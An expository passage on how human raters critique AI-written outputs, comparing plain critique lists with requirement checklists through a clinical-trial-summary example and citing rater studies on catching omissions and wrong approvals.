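Omissions and flaws in the output as a whole are the best reason to use a plain critique list. A list can include "The summary leaves out dizziness" without making the critic choose a passage, and it treats that critique the same way as one about a wrong number. Attaching the critique to a passage would save the rater little time, because there is no passage to find. For outputs where omissions are the main danger, a plain list is a better choice than a tool that rejects critiques without a quotation.

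However, a critique can have an anchor outside the output. Suppose the software shows the rater a checklist for the trial summary:

| Requirement | Where the summary meets it |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | First sentence |
| Effect on blood pressure | Second sentence |
| Side effects | Nowhere found |
| Number of dropouts | Third and fourth sentences, which conflict |
| Answers the user's question about safety | Nowhere found |

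Each critique now belongs to a requirement, and the software can link it to any relevant passages in the summary or the trial report. The rater can also see that the summary was supposed to include side effects, and therefore that leaving them out is a flaw. In programming, a written specification or a set of tests can serve the same purpose.

A checklist catches only the omissions that its author thought of. If the trial had ended early for an unexpected reason, none of these requirements would reveal that the summary left this out. An AI system could write a checklist for each source, but a system that overlooks the dizziness when it reads the report will probably leave it off the checklist too. A person or a different model should therefore write the list, preferably before seeing the output.

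Raters may also trust the entries the AI has marked as met. Teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial found the AI's wrong approvals harder to notice than its false reports of something missing. A link to a passage helps because the rater can check whether the passage meets the requirement. For example, the first sentence does give a number of participants, but the number is wrong.

Thellmann and colleagues ended each item with a more open question, asking translators whether they had captured all the important errors. A question like this could follow any checklist, and it is easy to add because nobody has to predict what might be missing. They didn't test whether it led translators to find more errors. Researchers could test this by asking only half of the raters. The same experiment could also compare a plain critique list with a checklist, as long as some of the planted omissions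 weren't on the checklist.
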